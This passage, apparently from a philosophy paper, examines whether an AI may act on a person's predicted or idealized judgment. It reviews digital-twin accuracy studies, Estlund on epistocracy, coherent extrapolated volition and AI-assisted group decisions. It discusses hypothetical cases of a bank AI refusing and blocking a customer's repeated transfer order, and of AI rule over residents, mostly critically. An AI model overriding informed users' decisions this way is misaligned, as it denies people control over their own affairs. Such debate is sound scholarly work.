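These tests all use people who can still answer. Earp and colleagues explain why it is hard to check predictions for a patient who has lost capacity. She can't confirm them at the time, and she may die or, if she recovers, the illness may have changed her views. Earp and colleagues suggest comparing predictions with the choices of competent people in hypothetical scenarios and, where possible, with what patients say shortly before losing capacity and after regaining it.

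A healthy person who says what they would want in a coma is also predicting their own wishes. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stayed stable, but about 30% changed in unexpected ways. A predictor could therefore match every answer patients give now and still be wrong about many of them when a decision has to be made.

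*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that the personalized predictor faces the dilemma in the paper's title. If Ana has written to her brother that she would never risk her savings on a restaurant, the predictor might be unnecessary, because the bank needs only the letter. If she has never said anything relevant, it might be unhelpful, with little to go on except what people like her tend to want. Many decisions fall between these two cases, though, and a model that could combine several faint hints might be useful there.

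### Normalized accuracy

Researchers have recently tried to predict a much wider range of answers with digital twins, language models that imitate a particular person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They then gave a language model each transcript and told it to answer as that person. The participants and their twins answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, and the participants answered them again two weeks later.

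The twins gave the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time. But the participants repeated their own earlier answers only 81.25% of the time, so Park and colleagues divided one figure by the other:

normalized accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85.

A score of 1 means that the twin matches the person's answers as often as she does herself. This adjustment is sensible, because a twin shouldn't be expected to be more consistent with Ana than Ana is, but it makes the score easy to misread. Earp and colleagues cite the result as an accuracy of about 85%, although the twins were wrong on nearly a third of the questions. Twins based only on age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so the interview accounts for only part of the 0.85.

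Even a twin with a score of 1 could make serious mistakes. Suppose Ana answers 100 questions and would answer 81 of them the same way two weeks later. A twin that matches 81 of her original answers scores 1. But its 19 errors could all be on questions she always answers the same way, such as whether she would help her brother. The score compares how many of her original answers Ana and the twin each match, without regard to which questions those are.

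The adjustment also treats changes in Ana's answers as noise. Some surely are, since people sometimes answer carelessly. But if she changed an answer because she had thought about it, her later answer would be closer to the considered judgment the AI is supposed to report, and a twin that predicted that later answer would get a lower score.

### Whether a twin resembles one person in particular

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduced a public dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), digital twins built from this dataset reach 71.7% accuracy, which is 87.7% of the accuracy people achieve when they answer the same questions again.

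In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the same twins a harder test. They invited the original participants back for 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies covered 164 outcomes on subjects such as politics, privacy, luxury goods and jobs. For each outcome, the researchers calculated accuracy as one minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. If Ana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one point out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 0.833.

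They also calculated the correlation across people for each outcome. This shows whether someone who is keener on an idea than most other people has a twin that is keener than most other twins. The results for different amounts of information were:

| What the model had about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Her answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
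| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The best twins' accuracy is equivalent to an average miss of about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about 2.2 for random answers. Hundreds of answers about the person improved accuracy by only 0.002 over the demographic facts, which was not statistically significant. They improved the correlation more, but it was still low at 0.197, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

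Park and colleagues report much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by predicting which opinions are popular, because almost everyone agrees with certain statements more than others. An AI that claims to carry out Ana's own judgment needs to do well on the measure that Peng and colleagues used. If her twin gives roughly the answer it would give for any woman of her age, income and politics, the AI is applying the judgment of people like Ana, and she could fairly object that this judgment isn't her own.

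Park and colleagues have since revised their paper and got better results on this point, using the much newer model Claude Opus 5.5 and adding survey answers to the interviews. They first reproduced the problem. A model given only demographic facts agreed with the actual person on 61% of questions and with a model given no information about anyone on 75%. With the interview and survey answers, the model agreed with the person on 73% and with the uninformed model on 64%. People agreed with their own answers two weeks later on 80%, so the model's normalized accuracy is about 0.91 (73% divided by 80%). The twins are no longer just generic, at least on survey questions about attitudes and background, though in about one case in ten the interview contained the answer.

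### Money, generosity and the twin's mistakes

The twins are weakest on choices close to Ana's, which involves money and someone she loves. Park and colleagues also had participants play five economic games for real money, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. The best-informed twins, built from a two-hour interview and a long survey, missed people's choices by 0.29 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. This was no better than predicting the average choice for everyone, which missed by 0.28. People's own later choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21.

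The twins also tended to choose more like the people in economics textbooks, who maximize their earnings. More information about the person reduced the other seven distortions but not this one. *Twin-2K-500* reports a similar result from one of its experiments, in which the twins always chose the option that is correct by the standards of rational choice, while the people chose it about 30% of the time.

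If a twin is more rational than the person, its answer differs from her present one but might be closer to her considered or idealized one, which someone who favours idealized judgment might welcome. A model with a plain bias towards money would produce the same result, so when Ana's twin keeps the savings, nobody can tell from the answer whether it matches her better judgment or fails to reflect how she feels about her brother. When Park and colleagues trained an open model on the participants' own responses, the bias towards earnings was replaced by a bias towards contributing too much. A twin built on that model might have sent the brother the money, and a defender of idealized judgment could call that Ana's better judgment too.

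For present answers, the researchers could tell that both biases were errors because they had the people's actual choices. They would have no such choices to compare with the idealized answer. A developer can still check parts of the reasoning, such as whether the AI has the odds right and whether Ana said she would never again live without a reserve. But the developer has nothing outside the model to test its inference from those facts to what Ana would decide without her limitations.

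### Asking her again after she has thought about it

Ana's considered answer is different, because she can eventually give it, so we can compare it with a prediction. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a system that was partly checked this way. Twins filled in surveys for paid online workers. The system accepted a twin's answer if the twin's confidence was above 75%, and otherwise put the question to the worker. It accepted 51.1% of the twins' answers. The workers also completed a reflection survey, so their own answers could be compared with the accepted ones. The researchers judged the twins highly accurate over 3,784 responses.

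This design is useful for Ana's AI because it asks the person when the prediction is doubtful and collects her own answer even when the prediction seems reliable. But reflecting on ordinary survey questions is very different from thinking about one's savings for a month, and people who have no new information mostly confirm their present answers.

A bank could run a stricter test than the record of disagreements Ana might keep, using customers who agreed to take part. When a customer ordered a risky transfer, the AI would record its prediction and keep it from her. The bank would then give her the relevant facts and a month to think, and ask her again. The facts should come from someone other than the AI, so that it couldn't talk her into the answer it had predicted. A control group would get the month but no new facts, because some customers would change their minds anyway. People in Park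 and colleagues' study changed about a fifth of their answers in two weeks without any help.

The bank would also need a better measure of success than overall accuracy. Suppose 100 customers take part and 20 of them change their minds. A rule that assumes no one will change her mind is right in 80 cases. If the AI predicts that 30 will change their minds and 15 of those do, it is right about those 15 and 65 of the other 70, so it is also right in 80 cases. But if the bank let the AI block transfers, the AI would stop 30 customers, half of whom would have stood by their orders after a month's thought.

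For this reason, the bank should look at how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the customer. Even that figure would include many customers who had never heard the AI's reasons. In the refusal case, Ana has read the reasons and repeated her order. Customers like her already have much of the information that was supposed to change their minds, so the AI is likely to be wrong about them more often than about the whole group.

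Asking customers later whether they are glad about a block would be a poor substitute. Sunstein's Mary liked whichever health plan her employer had put her in, and a customer whose money is still in her account may be content for a similar reason. If her brother's restaurant has since failed, her relief may come from knowing that, and not reflect what she would have judged beforehand.

A good result on this test would give the AI a better basis for acting while Ana is trekking. When she is at home, the bank can get her considered answer as the test does, so it doesn't need the prediction.

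### Whether people want decisions made this way

Surveys suggest that people want AI to help them more than they want it to decide for them. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), 289 respondents said how much of various tasks they would like AI to do. For personal finance, 17.0% of responses favoured having AI do all of it, and 18.7% favoured having it do none. Across all tasks, average trust was 3.02 for AI alone and 3.43 for people working with AI. Concern was highest for personal finance and mental health, which had the same average score.

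Patients seem warier still. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* reports interviews with 20 members of hospital advisory councils, who mostly agreed that AI has a role in health care. But their average rating for letting it make treatment decisions on its own was 1.38, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The group was small and highly educated, and all but one of the 21 people recruited were white. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of an AI proxy for planning end-of-life care, one participant wanted an AI without emotion that would make suggestions but leave the decision to a person.

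None of these surveys asked about an AI that would follow the respondent's own better judgment over her stated wishes, and people might think that better or worse than an AI with its own standards. Survey results also can't stand in for an individual's permission. If 17% of customers want a bank's AI to do everything, the bank may offer them that service, but their preference gives the bank no power over Ana, who might be among the 18.7%.

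Ana's AI could use its predictions to get her permission directly. Some commentators on the personalized predictor have suggested that it draft an advance directive for the patient to correct and approve while she still can. Ana's AI could likewise write out its understanding of her rules about money and ask her to edit it. The AI would then be following instructions she had checked and approved herself.

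### What a perfect prediction would leave open

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that substituted judgment combines a question about what the patient would have decided with a claim that the right choice is the one that matches the answer. Every experiment described here concerns what a person would decide. Better twins and better tests could settle that question completely without establishing that anyone may enforce the answer.

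A pollster who could predict every voter's choice without error would still have no right to fill in their ballots. Likewise, an AI that knew for certain on Monday that Ana would cancel her transfer by Friday could tell her so, but the decision to cancel would still be hers.

Shalowitz and colleagues found that a crude rule predicted patients' treatment preferences as accurately as their surrogates did. They then ask whether it matters more which treatment decisions get made or who makes them, and say that answering this requires normative analysis as well as data. Patients and their surrogates disagree about whose preferences should decide and about whether to use a predictor at all (*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*).

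## Whether one person's better judgment can govern other people

Ana may risk her own savings, but a closing time on her street also affects when her neighbours can sleep and how late they can sit outside. In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund's presumption against interference covers only self-regarding choices, and he leaves open which those are. A choice may stop being self-regarding either when it harms other people or puts them at risk, or when it interferes with their freedom to use what is theirs. If Ana naps in a neighbour's garden while he is away, she may harm nobody, but most people think the law may still forbid it. A rule for the whole street is other-regarding on either account, and so are the laws Estlund had in mind when he asked what makes experts boss.

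### Voting as a share in ruling other people

Estlund thinks the common description of democracy as self-government is misleading, because it makes a vote sound like a private decision on a larger scale. Even if a nation were a single agent with a right to run its own affairs, in making laws it would be ruling other agents, its members, and no member would be governing herself. A citizen who votes helps make laws that other citizens must obey under threat of punishment, and they do the same to her.

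Ana has a much stronger claim to make her own mistakes with her savings than with her neighbours' lives. Estlund therefore considers a familiar objection to epistocracy, that experts who take over the voters' decisions are treating adults like children, a weak argument for equal voting. The same point counts against the AI's defender, because if the idealized Ana has only the authority that Ana has, she too has a weak claim to decide what happens to the neighbours.

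Estlund looks instead at how legal power is distributed. He calls subjection symmetrical when no one has legal power over another person that the other lacks over them. With one vote each, the residents can make Ana turn her music down, and she can join in making them do the same. If the law gave graduates two votes, a graduate would have more power over Ana than she had over the graduate, even though both had to obey the resulting laws. Estlund hypothesizes that people have a right against asymmetrical legal subjection, which could explain why democratic laws may interfere with people when other laws may not. He doesn't assume this right is absolute, and he asks whether a large enough competence gap could override it.

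Symmetrical subjection is different from equal influence over a decision. Estlund compares a vote on the names of streets and buildings with a vote on local speed limits. Someone with two votes on the names has more influence than her neighbours, but it isn't clear that she has power over them, since a name imposes no burden and forces nobody to do anything. Someone with two votes on the speed limit does have power over the others, because the police will enforce the result. The closing time is like the speed limit because it too will be enforced.

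### The oracle in Rousseau's theory

People in a symmetrical arrangement are still subject to one another. Estlund describes the hope that democracy could spare people from being ruled against their will as a sort of Holy Grail, and he doubts that anyone has found it.

The eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that a citizen could be bound by a law she voted against and still obey only herself. As Estlund reads him, everyone has a private will and also shares in a general will. When citizens vote on a law, each gives her best judgment about whether it is consistent with the general will, and under good conditions the majority is almost certain to be right. A law that matches the general will matches a part of every citizen's own will, including the wills of those who voted against it.

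Estlund points out that, in this argument, the citizen is free because the law fits the general will, and voting is only a reliable way of finding out what that is. If a "knowing oracle or elite" found it by other means and ruled accordingly, everyone would be just as free. An idealized-value AI would be an obvious candidate for the oracle. On Rousseau's theory, if it found the general will, it could govern the whole street, and each resident would be obeying only her own will.

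Estlund doesn't rely on Rousseau's theory. He thinks each step is open to challenge, and grants them only to show that equal votes are not what makes Rousseau's citizens free. He also thinks Rousseau asked the wrong question. Rousseau wanted to know how people could live under political rule without being subject to one another. Estlund thinks they can't, and asks what could justify their subjection. If he accepted the theory, he would have little to say against an accurate oracle, the sort of ruler his objection to experts is about.

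*Beyond Personhood* (2024) treats combining many people's preferences in an AI as a political process. On its account of the general will, decisions become legitimate when individuals recommit themselves to that will and choose to accept it. An oracle could not meet this condition on its own, because people would have to choose to accept the general will themselves.

### How coherent extrapolated volition combines people

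Rousseau assumes there is a general will to find, but Yudkowsky accepts that people's idealized selves may not agree. The AI he proposes would act only on the wishes that cohere. Where people might end up wanting several different things, it would keep acceptable options open rather than choose among them.

For Yudkowsky, coherence increases as more people want something and as their wishes become stronger and more settled, and it decreases as more people object. Self-contradictory wishes, which he calls muddled, count for less, so a muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. If the AI simply multiplied numbers by strength, each person in the minority would have to count for more than six times as much as each person in the majority for the minority to win. Yudkowsky gives no formula, so somebody would have to choose one.

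Yudkowsky also wants objections to carry more weight than support. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably is a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, he thinks a young system should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

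Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds some simple cases. Nearly everyone would want an AI to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips, so the AI should do so. People may never agree on pizza toppings, so it should let them choose their own. Sometimes one outcome has to serve two people, as when a host can bring only one kind of juice for two guests. If they don't like any of the same juices, she should bring one that one guest likes and the other doesn't much mind, and toss a coin to decide who gets their favourite.

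Giving every idealized self equal weight doesn't settle what happens when they fail to agree, which can matter more than the weights. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised a parliamentary model for people unsure which moral theory is right. Its delegates have limited influence and can use much of it on the issues they care about most. If idealized selves bargained this way, a few committed vegans might be able to protect animals without a majority. But in Bostrom's original version, each delegate has some chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining fails. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing the danger in this rule.

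Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to make everyone else miserable, and the resources that could do the others one unit of good could also do them 100 units of harm. If there is no agreement, and every other possible dictator is as generous as possible, the others can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

The other 99% would do slightly better to give the 1% all the resources for some harmless purpose, an outcome the 99% value at 0. So a tiny group could take everything, even though everyone had equal weight. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough not to start from random dictatorship.

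### Five residents and a closing time

Five people live on Ana's street, and the proposed rule would close the terrace at ten. Ben, who lives next door, would like it open until midnight. In this example, the AI predicts everyone's idealized judgment perfectly.

| Resident | View of the rule now | View of the idealized self |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | For | For |
| Ben | Against | Against |
| Carla | Against | For |
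| Dev | For | For |
| Elif | Against | Against |

The rule would lose by three votes to two if the residents voted today, but it would pass by three to two if the AI counted the votes their idealized selves would cast.

If Ben thought about it for long enough, he would settle for eleven but still oppose ten. Neither his present judgment nor his idealized judgment authorizes the rule, so an AI that enforces it against him isn't following any judgment of his. Ana, Carla and Dev each have authority over their own lives but not over Ben's evenings, and they don't acquire it by agreeing with one another. If they may bind him, it must be because some principle entitles a majority to decide, and that principle needs a justification.

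Rousseau's answer to an outvoted citizen was that the citizen had misjudged the general will. That answer doesn't work for the idealized Ben, who has made no mistake and simply likes late evenings more than three of his neighbours do.

Carla's case is different because her idealized self would support the rule. Perhaps she says the noise doesn't bother her and hasn't noticed how badly she sleeps on Fridays. The self-sourced argument applies at most to her, and even that is doubtful if she has heard the AI's reasons and still objects, for the reasons Enoch gives in the salt case. But counting her idealized view also affects Ben, who would have kept his late evenings if the AI had counted her current view.

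The AI's defender might reply that Ben's idealized self could oppose the rule but still approve of settling such questions by counting idealized selves. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would want an AI built with the other's figure or a compromise, but both might accept one that worked out the answer from the evidence. Similarly, people who expect to disagree might agree in advance to extrapolate everyone's wishes, because nobody could yet persuade the others that her own wishes should prevail.

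This might be a good reason for Ben to accept the procedure. But if he actually accepts it, his own permission authorizes the AI, which then doesn't need the idealized Ben's approval. If only his idealized self would accept it, the AI is relying on hypothetical consent again, and the actual Ben may prefer a residents' meeting. The comparison also has a weakness, because the electron has a mass whatever the scientists believe, and it isn't obvious that a terrace has a correct closing time.

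Yudkowsky's AI would probably not impose the rule. Three to two isn't strong agreement, especially if both opponents know clearly what they want. Ben would therefore have more protection under coherent extrapolated volition than under an ordinary majority vote. But everyone on the street has to live with the same closing time, so the AI can't leave the choice to individuals as it can with pizza toppings. If it does nothing, the terrace stays open as late as the owner likes and Ana and Dev lie awake.

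Even if the AI should decide, it could count the idealized selves in more than one fair way. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, give an example in which two common voting rules pick different winners from the same seven rankings. The same thing can happen on Ana's street. Suppose the idealized Ana, Carla and Dev prefer ten, then eleven, then midnight, while the idealized Ben and Elif prefer eleven, then midnight, then ten. If only first choices count, ten wins by three to two. Another rule gives two points to each resident's first choice, one to the second and none to the last:

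| Closing time | Points from Ana, Carla and Dev | Points from Ben and Elif | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Eleven | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Midnight | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Now eleven wins. Supporters of each option could defend it, since ten beats eleven head to head and nobody ranks eleven last. Whichever rule the designers chose, they could truthfully say they had given everyone's better judgment equal weight.

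### Whether equal weight makes the subjection symmetrical

If the designers choose one of these rules and count each idealized self once, no resident has more power over the others than they have over her, so their subjection to one another looks symmetrical. But this is partly because none of them has any power. The subjects of an absolute monarch may be equal in the same way. To tell whether the whole arrangement is symmetrical, we also have to consider whoever runs the system.

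An ordinary voter can vote as she likes and change her mind on the morning of the election, but if Ben changes his mind about the terrace tomorrow, the AI's result may stay the same. His idealized judgment affects that result much as his blood pressure affects a diagnosis. The doctor takes the reading into account, but Ben doesn't make the diagnosis.

The AI's designers have power over Ben through it, as Ana's bank has power through hers, so the defender can't say that nobody has power over him just because the AI isn't a person. In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, people are subject to whoever could make laws that apply to them, even if no one makes any. If the AI's rules have the force of law on the street, the residents are subject to the company that built it. By switching from counting first choices to awarding points, the company could make the terrace close at eleven instead of ten. The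 residents have no such power over the company.

Giving the designers only one vote each would not solve this. Estlund notes that even when everyone has an equal vote on a law, people it doesn't cover can have power over those it does, because the people it covers have no comparable power in return. He compares them to officials of a colonizing state who have a say over a colony. A designer who lives in another city would be in much the same position, even if she meant well.

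The residents could reduce the asymmetry by adopting the system in an ordinary vote and keeping the right to repeal it in another. The designers would then be more like a firm the residents had hired to count the ballots. Ben might still lose, but he would have as much power to change the arrangement as any of his neighbours.

### What a people would lose if an AI decided for it

In discussing who should align AI, Steingrüber and Baum distinguish objections to expert rule that depend on its consequences from those that don't. Expert rule might be objectionable because it increased inequality, for example, but if it amounted to domination, it would be objectionable even if its results were good.

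Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, offers an objection that would hold however good the AI's decisions were. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to rule by an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any human beings, individually or collectively. Some of them might fail because, for instance, an AI has no social class whose prejudices it might share and need not rank some citizens above others.

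Donahue's own objection is that epistocracy, in any form, gives a people as a group too little opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. Suppose an AI had imposed fair voting laws on the United States in 1900. The country would have been more just, and individual Americans could still have been brave or generous. But they would not have ended the injustice together by arguing, marching and eventually changing the law.

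The objection also seems to apply to an AI that follows people's idealized selves. Even if their better selves would have chosen the good law, that doesn't make it the people's own achievement, just as a student who would have solved a problem after another week's work has not solved it.

It is less clear how much weight the objection should have. Black Americans who couldn't vote in 1900 would have had good reason to prefer an immediate law from the AI to an act of Congress 65 years later, and it would be hard to tell them to wait because the nation needed the chance to improve itself. The objection is more persuasive against handing over every decision, or where waiting does little harm. If Ana and her neighbours spend an evening arguing and settle on eleven, they have achieved something small together.

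Others think that people should hand over many major decisions to AIs. An essay in Forethought's newsletter argues that we should expect AIs to make much better decisions than we do on a range of important subjects. It favours AIs that revise their values through careful philosophical thinking, on the view that locking in something close to present human values would probably lose almost all possible value. Such an AI would act on its own reflection, not on anybody's idealized judgment, so the self-sourced argument would not support its authority, and Estlund's question would apply to it directly.

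### Whether the result should inform or bind

An AI could also look for a collective judgment and leave the decision to people. Revel and Pénigaud describe the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that looks for statements a group can agree on. Each member privately writes an opinion. A language model drafts possible group statements, and other models predict how each member would rank them, based on her earlier rankings of statements on other topics. The system combines the predicted rankings and selects four drafts, which the members rank themselves. They then comment on the winner, and the process repeats. The groups had about five members on average, so the system would suit Ana's street.

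Revel and Pénigaud think that tools like this can help people discover what they have in common, but that letting the results bind anyone would be a dangerous mistake. They argue that voting makes equality visible because each citizen fills in one ballot and can understand how officials count it, whereas nobody can easily check that a language model gave every opinion equal attention. They also argue that citizens can hold an official accountable by asking her to justify a decision and expecting her to stand by her answer, but a language model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything. Finally, they worry that people would stop contesting the judgments of an AI they believed to be superintelligent, and so defer to it unconditionally.

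Revel and Pénigaud also doubt that a people has a single will for an AI to discover. Some representations of such a will are reasonable because they respond to real changes in what people want, but all of them are fallible. Revel and Pénigaud would use these representations for guidance, without treating them as fixed or binding. They warn that if one were accepted as a perfect expression of what the people want, rulers could silence opponents in the name of a will that the opponents supposedly share.

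Some of these reasons may weaken as the technology improves. Engineers might find ways to show how much weight a model gave each opinion, and five neighbours can read one another's statements anyway. But the worry about deference is likely to grow, because people will find a more capable AI harder to contradict.

On Ana's street, the AI could tell Carla why it thinks she would come to prefer an earlier closing time. It could also tell all five residents that, after reflection, eleven would be everyone's first or second choice. It would need to be careful about what it revealed, since Carla might not want her neighbours to hear about her sleep. The residents could then vote. If Carla changed her mind, the vote would be her own, and Ben could ask her about it.

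### Democracy also binds its losers

The defender can reply that the AI may treat Ben no worse than a democracy would. People who lose a vote have to obey laws that they opposed and might still oppose after long reflection, and Estlund says that democracy is a pattern of subjection. He also thinks that democratic laws bind people partly because democratic procedures tend to decide well. Counting informed, considered judgments should lead to better decisions than counting hasty or mistaken ones. The AI gives Ben's informed view as much weight as anyone else's, and on the next question, perhaps parking, idealization might change Elif's vote in his favour.

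Ben can't complain merely because he lost, or because nothing of his own authorizes the result, since both are true of many people who lose elections. But he can complain about the way he lost. In an ordinary vote, Carla would have voted with him, and he could have tried to persuade his neighbours beforehand and to get the rule repealed afterward. The AI counted Carla on the other side, and he can't win her back by persuading her, because she already agrees with him.

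Ben may also doubt that the AI has read Carla correctly, whereas with a show of hands he could see her vote for himself. The AI's predictions are perfect in the example, but Ben has no way of knowing that, so his doubt would be reasonable. Estlund's qualified acceptability requirement gives weight to reasonable doubts about a ruler's claim to know better, and here the AI claims to know Carla's mind better than she does.

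A powerful AI could also remove a restraint on majorities that matters little for a terrace but a great deal for a country. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* points out that in ordinary politics, persecuting nearly half the population is dangerous for whoever tries it, so a slim majority with only a faint wish to do so won't back a plan likely to end in civil war. An AI powerful enough to guarantee the majority's victory would remove that danger, and even a weak preference for persecution could then be enough. One remedy would be to make the majority's victory less certain, for example by having idealized delegates negotiate. But as Cederborg's 1% shows, the outcome could then depend on what happens if the negotiations fail, and somebody would have to decide that in advance.
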